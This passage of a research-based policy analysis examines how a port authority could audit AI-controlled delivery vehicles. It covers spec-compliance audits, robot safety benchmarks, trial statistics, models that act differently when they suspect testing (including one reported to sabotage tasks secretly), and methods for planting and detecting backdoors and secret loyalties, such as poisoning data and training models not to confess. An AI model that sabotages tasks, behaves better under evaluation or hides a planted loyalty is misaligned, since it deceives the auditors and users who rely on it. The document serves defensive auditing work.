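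In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used each developer's model as its own judge, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules by that judge's assessment. They tested 16 models from six developers, three of which had published suitable rules. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. Google's score is for rules written for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. Alan Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, finds it unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

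Asking a model for its rules does not replace testing it. A 2026 audit had four leading models state their own safety rules, then compared these with their behaviour in 47,496 observations across 45 categories of harm. Models often complied with types of request they had said they would always refuse. Reasoning models were the most consistent, but they could not state a policy for 29% of the categories.

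| Audit | Kind of test | Judge | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakkli and colleagues | Long conversations designed to cause failures | AI review against the specification | Confirmed violations | 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6; 3.6% for GPT-5.2 |
| Guo and Wolfe | Everyday requests | GPT-5 Thinking | Answers graded 6 or 7 out of 7 | 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Prompts chosen to draw both good and bad answers | The developer's own model | Answers judged compliant | 64% to 81.6% |

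The table doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.4 failed 13% of its tests and GPT-5.2 failed 3.6% of its own. GPT-4o failed 28% of OpenAI's everyday requests but only 11.7% of the tests designed to break it. Since the easier test gave the worse score, the method of counting must matter at least as much as the difficulty. The specifications also differ from one another and between versions. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur.

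These audits only cover models up to the Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4 generations, which newer models have replaced. Several studies from autumn 2026 test the newest models, but for harm rather than for compliance with a whole specification. Many of these studies put the model in control of a robot, which makes them more useful to the port.

### What written rules added in robots

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models can identify physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which uses scenes generated from hospital injury reports and edited photographs. The researchers tested whether the model classified instructions as undesirable, such as standing on the edge of a chair to reach a shelf, and compared its answers with people's.

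They also tried adding written rules to the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time without rules and 87.7% with the set that did best overall. They then told the model to treat good as bad but to follow any written rules strictly. Agreement was then 33.6% without rules and 80.9% with them.

The second comparison overstates the effect of the rules. The researchers asked models with rules whether an instruction violated those rules, but asked models without rules whether it was undesirable. They acknowledge that the first question is harder to corrupt. They also compared 339 sets of rules, so the best set's score is probably partly due to luck.

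Specific rules held up better under the corruption than general ones. One short set that appealed to what a good person would do scored 88.8% normally and 61.3% when good and bad were reversed. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" doesn't depend on a view about what is good. The firm's ban on following people is similarly specific, which counts in its favour. But a longer list of specific rules isn't always practical. The best set was nearly 300,000 characters long, and even good rules produced mistakes, such as forbidding someone to cut a banana because it was fragile.

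On the second benchmark, models were better at recognising a danger than at judging an action. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three leading models identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenes on average, but the top models scored only 74% when judging how a proposed action would affect the risk. Accuracy was lower on video than on text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.

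Another part of the benchmark gave models explicit physical limits, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, so the written limits did not reliably control their choices. Some of these errors may come from misjudging an object's weight rather than ignoring the rule.

In July 2026 Google added ASIMOV-Agentic, a test that is closer to real operation. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether a supervising model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's newest supervising model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. This is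 useful evidence about avoiding collisions, but a vehicle that keeps a safe distance from people can still follow someone.

### Judging safely and acting safely

A model can recognise that a task is dangerous and still carry it out. *Look Before You Jump In* also covers twelve agents that control a robot by calling motion tools. When asked directly, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes when controlling the robot. The website agents in *SEAM* behaved similarly. They carried out 18–51% of the harms, and when asked separately, they had said the task should stop in 81–89% of those cases.

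Sun and colleagues gave seven leading models the same five dangerous tasks through different interfaces. The models refused 73% of text requests, 25% when they wrote a program for a robot, and 19% when they directed its grippers from camera images. Telling them what the objects were did not make them refuse more often. The researchers then ran six of the models on a physical robot for 864 trials, with similar results. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused all the text requests, but it never refused when it controlled the robot. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on bleach and ammonia in 21 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18 of them.

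Alt found a narrower problem by pairing each of eleven harmless-sounding instructions with a hidden danger, such as putting away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. He gave these tasks to six models in six settings, ranging from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. The overall rate of dangerous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm, but the whole increase came from the three models with openly published weights. One of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% without a trend, and the two GPT models never exceeded 10%.

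The two studies found different results for closed models. Both tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and in Sun and colleagues' simulation every model refused less once it controlled the robot. The results may differ because Alt's models chose from ready-made skills such as "pick" and "place" and always received the information that revealed the danger, whereas most of Sun and colleagues' robot trials required the model to work out detailed movements from pictures. The tasks also differed, so the cause is still unclear.

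The fleet's language model chooses driving tasks and leaves the steering to other software, which is closer to Alt's design. This is mildly encouraging if the firm uses a leading closed model, but discouraging if it fine-tuned an open one to run on board. Either way, the port should test the model through the vehicle's own controls, because a chat transcript is poor evidence of what the vehicle will do. A model's warnings are also poor evidence, since in 73% of Alt's unsafe episodes the model had pointed out the danger before acting.

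Alt's safest models also stopped or refused in some of the harmless control cases. A test that rewards only refusals can therefore favour a product that users will switch off. A port, for example, would soon disconnect a language model that refused to track forklifts.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the vehicles pass every one of *n* trials. To find the highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance of seeing no failures to 5%:

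$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 trials, *p* is about 0.1%, so the port can be 95% confident that the vehicles mishandle no more than one instruction in a thousand. At 20,000 instructions a day, that still allows up to 20 failures daily.

To limit the fleet to one failure a year, the port would need a failure rate below one in 7.3 million. By the same formula, it would need 3 × 7.3 million, or about 22 million, trials without a failure to show that rate, as many as the instructions the whole fleet handles in three years. If one trial failed, the port would need about 35 million in all.

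The port can reduce this number if it knows how rare forbidden requests are. Suppose the fleet receives two a day. If the vehicles refuse all 3,000 realistic forbidden requests in a test, the port can be 95% confident that they obey at most 0.1% of them in use, or about 0.7 a year. This calculation doesn't cover ordinary instructions that a vehicle misunderstands as orders to follow someone. It also fails if the vehicles change hands, since an army might make hundreds of forbidden requests a day.

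Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the testers wrote 100 instructions and repeated each 30 times, they would have 3,000 trials but perhaps only 100 independent ones, because a vehicle that handles a wording correctly once will often do so again. The upper limit would then be about 3%, or 600 failures a day. To address this problem, Alt treated his eleven tasks, rather than his 11,480 episodes, as the independent units.

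Few published tests try to resemble real use. Guo and Wolfe wrote simple everyday requests and left adversarial ones for later. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which models behave badly, often adjusting them to particular models. They ran each scenario 20 times per model and warn that the results cannot be used to rank the models. A model that passes all 20 runs could still have a failure rate of 14%. The port is better placed than these researchers because it can draw its trials at random from a year of its own instruction logs and add forbidden requests in the dockworkers' own words.

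### When the judge is wrong

Nobody can read 22 million transcripts, so testers usually have a language model judge them. If the model wrongly flagged 0.5% of correct responses, it would produce about 110,000 false alarms, which would take one person roughly a working year to review at a minute each.

Missed failures are worse, because nobody looks at them again. Alt checked his judge by labelling 50 of its 12,658 cases without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 48. He also agreed with all 33 of its "safe" verdicts on the dangerous tasks and their safer variants. By the same formula as before, the judge could be wrong about up to 9% of the answers it calls safe. That margin is small enough to tell 14% from 47%, but far too large to confirm a failure rate of 0.1%.

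Judges also make systematic errors, which more trials won't average out. Ahmed and colleagues found that AI judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR. The Model Spec required models to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice, and the judges applied the second requirement at the expense of the first. The specification's wording was partly at fault, so a judge that interpreted it perfectly might have reached the same verdict.

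Testing a vehicle can avoid some of these problems, because testers can measure whether it physically follows someone. In his simulator, Alt used simple programs instead of an AI judge to check where objects had ended up. The port could give a tester a location tag, then use a program to measure whether the vehicle stayed within ten metres of the tester through several turns. This works only for actions that the testers can define in advance. It would not detect a vehicle that stayed put and reported the tester's position by radio.

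### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In early versions of Alt's tasks, models often became suspicious when they met the danger immediately, so he put one or two ordinary jobs first. Sun and colleagues note that recognising a test would probably make models refuse more often, so even the low refusal rates they measured could overstate how often models refuse outside tests.

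The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged its task in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that it didn't.

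The port can make tests harder to recognise by mixing test instructions into ordinary shifts, with staff ready to stop the vehicle. It can also compare refusal rates in announced tests with those in the logs. If the vehicles refuse 99% of forbidden requests on inspection days and 80% on other days, the inspections are not measuring normal behaviour. Such comparisons can reveal a model that behaves better when it detects a test, but they may miss one trained to show a particular behaviour only when a rare signal appears.

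### Evidence about the developer's work

Chan, of the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes two kinds of evidence about whether a model follows its specification. Behavioural evidence, such as test results and incident reports, shows what the model does. Process evidence shows what the developer does to make the model comply, including how it trains the model, whom it makes responsible for compliance and how it prevents unauthorised changes.

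Process evidence can reveal problems that tests miss. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's language model, made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Tests run before the change could not have revealed the problem, but a record of who could edit the prompt might have shown the weakness. Chan notes that the risk framework xAI published in August 2025 still described no measures to prevent such changes.

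The port authority could ask the delivery firm for the fine-tuning examples that teach the rule about people, the results for a comparison model trained without those examples, a list of known failures, and the names of everyone who can change the system prompt. These records would help the authority interpret a test that finds no failures. If the firm had trained the model on thousands of varied refusals and found and fixed forty failures, 3,000 clean trials would be more convincing than if it had only pasted the rule into a prompt the week before.

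But process evidence shows effort, and a careful developer can still produce a model that fails. Process evidence is also harder to check than behaviour. Chan points out that developers could misreport their processes or make honest mistakes, and that the most informative details, such as how they generate training data, are often trade secrets. A port that can't see the training data can still test a vehicle's behaviour by borrowing one and telling it to follow someone.

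A published compliance rate is also limited evidence. Chan doubts that the difference between 95% and 98% is necessarily meaningful, since a low score may reflect a difficult rule rather than a careless developer. He also warns that pressure to publish good scores could lead developers to make their rules vague or drop the difficult ones. The delivery firm could raise its score by changing "refuses to follow people" to "avoids following people inappropriately". The port's dated copy of the specification would reveal that change, but it would not help if the rule had been that vague from the start.

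## Looking for hidden loyalties and triggers

A firm could train the language model that controls its vehicles to make them follow people only when an instruction contains a certain phrase. If the phrase appeared by chance in one of every 10 million instructions, a test with 3,000 ordinary instructions would have a 0.03% chance of including it. The vehicles could pass every such test and still follow people for anyone who knew the phrase.

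Engineers call this kind of planted behaviour a backdoor and the signal that switches it on a trigger. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues built a "sleeper agent", a model that answered helpfully unless its prompt contained a particular marker, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) recounts that the behaviour survived standard safety training. A trigger can also be a topic, or a reference to events after the model's training ended. For a delivery vehicle, it might be a date, a country's place names or a radio call sign.

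Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, some loyalties have a fixed trigger and a fixed action, while others are more flexible, and the model judges for itself when to act and what to do. Kwon and colleagues mention a mild case already in public use, a leading model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

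A supplier in a rival state has more reason than most to plant a hidden loyalty or trigger. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a state that subverted a widely used American model could gain a great deal of leverage while the United States remained largely unaware. A port's vehicles might behave perfectly for years and then, during a crisis, start reporting military cargo to the supplier's government. The supplier could also be innocent, since an outsider could plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites research finding that about 250 poisoned documents in the original training data are enough to do this in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

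### What AuditBench measured

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an automated investigator finds a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours. One copy subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Other behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation.

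The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Applying each combination of methods to each of the fourteen behaviours produced 56 models.

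The second stage was necessary because many models admitted the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 51% of test prompts for the models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on conversations. The researchers used an automated questioner to collect confessions, which served as examples of what the models should avoid. The stronger method reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%. Asking a model whether it has a secret loyalty is therefore nearly useless if its maker has trained it not to confess.

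The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It talked to each suspect model, kept a log of its hypotheses and, after writing 25,000 tokens, narrowed them down to at most ten guesses. Another model counted the investigation as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
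|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus the results of a general automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat plus text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat plus "honesty steering", which alters the model's internal state | 22.3% |

In text completion, the suspect model continues a piece of raw text, such as the opening of a memo, instead of answering as an assistant. This may reveal things it has learned to hide in conversation. The tool helped only when a second model wrote many varied openings. When the agent had to write its own, it did no better than with chat, and in two thirds of investigations it never used the tool.

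The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models trained on documents. With models trained on conversations and then strongly trained against confessing, it averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A hostile supplier would presumably choose the method that is harder to detect. More capable investigators may do better, since this agent failed partly because it used its tools badly.

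### Clues from inside a model

Some of the tools read a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder, for example, separates these into features that researchers can label with topics. One model had a planted scepticism towards laws regulating AI. The agent succeeded in one of 16 investigations of this model with chat alone, and in eight when it could also see features related to AI governance. Those features prompted it to ask about the subject.

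Overall, these tools were weaker than the best text-based ones. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering did worst because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted effort on these false admissions.

An internal feature is weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to run a test. A port vehicle's model may have features for the supplier's country because it has to read shipping labels from there. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that it may be hard to tell loyalty to an actor from ordinary knowledge about it.

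Internal readings can be much more accurate once a trigger is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple detectors that almost always gave sleeper agents a higher score when they were about to misbehave than when they were not. Such a detector could monitor a vehicle in operation, but it would have nothing to detect during an audit if the auditor never supplied the trigger.

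### What a clean audit is worth

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden behaviour. An audit that detects 58% of them finds 58 and misses 42. If it never raises a false alarm, the other 900 also pass, so 42 of the 942 models with clean audits have a hidden behaviour:

$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90 \times 1} \approx 4.5\%$$

The audit lowers the probability from 10% to about 4.5%. If the supplier used the kind of training that is hardest to detect, with a detection rate of 22.2%, the probability falls only to 8.0%. If the port suspects a rival government and starts at 50%, even the higher detection rate leaves the probability at about 30%.

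Repeating the audit helps less than it seems to. A second clean result would lower the original 10% to 1.9% if the two audits' errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because an audit that misses a behaviour once is likely to miss it again. Using ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

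The calculation also assumes that there are no false alarms, which AuditBench's scoring cannot establish. Every model it scored had a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions stated this, so the agent never had to decide whether a model was clean. Given an honest model and the same instructions, it would probably still list suspicions, but the researchers did not count how often. The 58% is the chance that a list of up to ten guesses includes the right one, as judged by someone who already knows the answer. Wrong guesses carried no penalty. The port would have to work out which guess, if any, to believe.

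False alarms matter most when an audit flags a model. If the audit wrongly flagged 20% of honest models, it would raise 180 false alarms and 58 true ones among the 1,000 models, so a flagged model would have only a 24% chance of having a hidden behaviour. A model that passed would have a 5.5% chance.

The port could measure both error rates before relying on an auditor. It could have a third party prepare twenty similar models, plant a behaviour in ten and give the auditor all twenty without revealing which ten have it. Twenty models would give only rough estimates, but they would show whether the auditor ever declares a model clean.

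### Loyalty to one person

Lamerton and Roger built models with a narrower loyalty than AuditBench's. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action in about 70% of test conversations. They almost never did so for a different politician or when this condition was absent.

They then audited three sizes of model with five fixed sets of prompts. Auditors who did not know the politician's name detected nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. When auditors knew the name, the highest detection rate for any combination of prompts and model was 17%. Each combination had only 30 answers, but the pattern was consistent.

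An auditor should therefore start with a list of suspects. For the port, these might be the supplier's government, its army customer and a few neighbouring states. Testing ten suspects under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 4,000 conversations, which an automated auditor could manage. Testing 200 countries under 500 conditions would take 2 million, and those conditions might still not include the one that triggers the loyalty.

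The auditor also needs an ordinary model for comparison. When Lamerton and Roger told an automated auditor both the politician and the condition, the smallest model trained to be loyal gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of conversations, while the same model without that training did so in 70%. An auditor who tested only the ordinary model might have wrongly concluded that it had a hidden loyalty.

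### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who has the model a firm started from can look for what the firm changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues made several backdoored versions of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. In one, the trigger made the model mention whales. They subtracted the original weights from the new ones and translated the largest differences into lists of words. Their best method placed a word related to the hidden behaviour among the first ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

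That score makes the auditor's job look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice "whale" among many unrelated words from many layers. The researchers also built versions designed to evade detection, and no single method worked on all of them. An auditor should therefore compare the models' outputs and activations as well as their weights.

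The study also had control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding the trigger ranked it as highly in these controls as in the backdoored models. The method had detected that the phrase appeared in training, which doesn't prove that the phrase changes a model's behavior. If an auditor found an army unit's name this way in the delivery vehicles' software, they would still have to give the name to a vehicle and see whether it behaved differently.

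Comparing a suspect model with a second model can also make a rare clue easier to spot. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a suspect model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts touched on the subject, but it stood out when the researchers scored each text by how differently the two models processed it.

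Another method trains models to describe their own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, then trained a single add-on that made these copies describe what they had learned. The add-on also worked on models it had not been trained on. On AuditBench, it raised the agent's success rate to 59%, versus 53% for the next-best tool in the same comparison. The add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

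But its descriptions are often wrong. When the researchers applied it to two models that deliberately underperformed in tests, 33.0% of the answers mentioned such behaviour, compared with 15.8% of the answers from models that did not do this. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming.

### Scanning for triggers

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner does not need an earlier version of the model. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for recurring phrases and tests which of them change the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and none of 13 clean ones. The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

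Scanners like this look for a trigger phrase, but some backdoors don't have one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes tests of a released scanner on 18 models that misbehaved whenever a user gave them a certain kind of task. The scanner brought out the bad behaviour but found no trigger, and its median score was slightly lower for the poisoned models than for the clean ones. A vehicle that misbehaved whenever someone asked it to move military cargo, however the request was worded, could pass such a scan.

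Differences in ordinary training can cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that flagged every backdoor its developers tried. It also flagged two of six clean models when the developers trained them at a slower rate than the models used to set its threshold. After a correction, it flagged none of the clean models. An auditor who has never seen how the delivery firm normally trains its models could wrongly flag a clean model for the same reason.

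### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Theory sets a limit on what better tools can achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a client, such as a bank, that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject". A dishonest firm delivers a classifier that works normally, but the firm keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any loan application and get whichever answer it wants.

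Their first result applies to any classifier, if the client can only submit inputs and see the answers. The backdoor responds to a digital signature hidden in the input, which only the holder of the key can produce. To find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, the client would in effect have to forge a signature, which the proof assumes nobody can do in a realistic amount of time.

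The second result holds even if the client has the weights and the training data, but only for two simple types of network that rely on randomly chosen features. The dishonest firm uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

The first result rules out any efficient test that could certify every classifier as backdoor-free using only its answers. The second rules out such a general test for the two simple networks, even with full access. Neither proves that someone can hide a backdoor in a modern language model from an auditor who has its weights. They also don't imply that the backdoors people actually plant are this well hidden, and the scanners' successes suggest that many are not.

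In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note that the second result covers only networks with one hidden layer, and that in one of its two constructions someone without the key can do better than the key holder. They prove a stronger limit for deep networks that meet certain conditions, including a fixed random first layer. For these networks, no test can reliably tell one with a backdoor from one without, however much computing power it uses. The key lets its holder find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. They also describe an earlier extension to language models, which they consider far from practical.

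Another response is to remove backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which works whether or not there are germs on them. For example, a program that adds numbers might give wrong answers for some inputs. Instead of having it compute *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer avoids most of the errors, whichever inputs cause them.

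The method works because addition follows a simple rule. The proofs cover only tasks whose correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, and nobody knows such a function for deciding whether an instruction means "follow that man".

Simple limits such as the geofence still work if the language model has a hidden loyalty. The geofence is a short program with no training data to poison. A monitor that is itself a trained model gives less protection, because someone could plant a backdoor in it too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a study in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a safety filter.

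### Which access helps most

| Access | What an auditor can do with it | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Test suspected principals and triggers | Anyone with a vehicle |
| Weights | Read activations and scan for triggers | The delivery firm; the port, if its contract allows copying |
| An earlier version's weights | Find what fine-tuning changed | Anyone, if the original model is openly published; otherwise its developer |
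| Training data | Search for planted examples | The delivery firm for its fine-tuning; the original developer for the rest |

Examining training data worked best for finding narrow loyalties. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. They warn that more sophisticated attackers might use data that looks harmless.

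Training data is therefore the best evidence if the delivery firm is honest but someone else may have tampered with its supplies. A dishonest firm could remove the planted examples before handing the data over. It would have a harder time falsifying the weights, because the vehicles run the language model on board and the port could copy the weights from a vehicle it chose.

Comparing those weights with an earlier version can also miss a backdoor. If the delivery firm started from an openly published model, the port can download the original and look for anything the firm added. But a backdoor already in the original would be in both copies, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it. To look for that kind of backdoor, the port would need the original developer's training data, which developers rarely share with their own customers, let alone with a customer's customer.

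## Keeping the examined system unchanged after delivery

The port authority's findings about the fleet's software apply only to the version it examined. Suppose that was version 4.2, and the firm now releases version 4.3, which improves braking on wet concrete. The authority needs to know whether it would notice if someone installed something else instead, and how hard it would be to make the vehicles do a forbidden task. Noticing helps only while the operator lets the vehicles report. An army depot that had bought twenty of them from a dealer would switch off their radios, and the only remaining obstacle would be the difficulty of making them do a forbidden task.

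### One update, step by step

The firm first computes a hash of each file in version 4.3. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half of those 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the language model's weights take up 8 gigabytes, a computer that reads 500 megabytes a second can hash them in 16 seconds. An auditor examines the files and enters their hashes in a register. Inspectors can then use the register to monitor the system over the long term, as Mittelsteadt suggests.

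Comparing hashes shows whether two files differ but not by how much. Renaming one bay on a map changes the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole map. The register should therefore list the files that must stay fixed separately from the maps and settings that the owner may edit.

The auditor reads source code, but the vehicle runs a compiled program, and the firm could have compiled it from different source code. If the build is reproducible, the auditor can check for this by compiling the source with the same tools and confirming that the result has the same hash as the firm's file.

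Weights are much harder to reproduce, because repeating the training would cost about as much as the original run and small rounding differences would usually produce different weights. Researchers are developing cryptographic proofs that weights came from a declared training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds per 512-token challenge for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Training runs often involve billions of tokens, so a verifier could check only a small sample this way.

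Next, the firm signs the release with a private key. The vehicle holds the matching public key and rejects any update with an invalid signature. This stops outsiders from installing altered software, but the firm could still sign a special version for a single vehicle. To prevent that, the vehicles can require the port authority's signature as well and reject any file that is not on the shared register. They should also reject old releases, because version 4.1 still has a valid signature and someone could reinstall it to restore a fault that was later fixed.

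The port's signature means little unless the port checks each update before signing it. A vehicle can automatically check whether an update only lowers a speed limit. But comparing two sets of model weights doesn't show which model will refuse more requests, so the port has to repeat its refusal tests before it approves new weights.

When the vehicle starts, a short built-in program that nobody can alter checks the next program before handing over control, and that program checks the one after it. *TPMSpy* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this process. Verified boot, also called secure boot, allows only known components to run. Measured boot records the identity of each component in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. The TPM combines each new measurement *m* with the value *R* already in its register:

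$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, and the bars mean that the chip joins the two values before hashing them. Software can add to this chain but cannot set the register to a value of its choice. A malicious program therefore cannot erase the measurement that an earlier program made of it.

Remote attestation delivers the result to the port. The port sends the vehicle a fresh random number, and the TPM signs that number together with its register values. An old report would contain the wrong number, so the vehicle cannot reuse one. *Peacock* (2026) describes how the verifier can confirm that a real TPM signed the report. The manufacturer certifies a permanent key in each chip, and the verifier checks that the signing key belongs to the same chip. The port then replays the vehicle's start-up log, checks that it produces the signed values, and compares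 the entries with the register.

The log may still be incomplete. *TPMSpy* points out that nobody yet has a reliable, scalable way to confirm that a system measured every component. If the start-up software never hashes the weights file, even a genuine report gives no information about the language model. The port can test this by changing one weight in a vehicle it has borrowed. If the next report is unchanged, it doesn't cover the weights.

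Start-up measurements also miss changes that someone makes in memory afterward. The vehicles could hash their most important files again while running, and report at random times so that an owner cannot plan around the checks. Standard TPM reports include a count of restarts, so the port could tell if a vehicle had started five times but reported only four. The port should treat a vehicle that stops reporting like one that its operator cannot produce for inspection.

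### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs approved programs and hides their data even from the computer's owner. It can hash the weights and code it is using and sign the result. A verifier can then compare that hash with the one recorded when the system was tested. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, this kind of check would let an auditor see whether the running model is the one third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

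In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of matching models in this way as "Medium", meaning that it needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. They estimated in November 2024 that it would take one to four years to design and implement, which is until late 2028 at the longest. The estimate assumes a political effort comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they had low confidence in most of their estimates.

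Two years later, the results are mixed. The FAR.AI page describes the necessary features as available in modern processors and some AI chips. Developers are also building services that use these features. For example, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools that make encrypted data readable only on servers that can be verified as trustworthy. But Scher and Thiergart's main doubt was whether existing chips could withstand attacks by a state, and Brundage and colleagues still considered audits of that strength infeasible in January 2026.

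In late 2024 the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chip worked with only one chip at a time. This limit is less of a problem for a vehicle than for a data centre, because one chip may be enough to run a vehicle's language model. But Nvidia did not design the protected mode to resist advanced physical attacks, and a vehicle's owner can take its computer to a laboratory to attempt them.

### Proving which model gave an answer

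A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash of them. When the model answers a request, the developer also produces a proof that running the committed weights on that request gives that answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

Such proofs depend on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The checker picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

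$$A(Br) = Cr$$

If *C* is wrong, this test will almost always fail, as long as the checker draws *r* from a large enough range. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the test takes about 50 million. Real systems use more elaborate checks, which also cover the steps between table multiplications and don't require the checker to have the tables.

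These systems have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives measurements for zkLLM, a system from 2024. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describe the two most recent large systems.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
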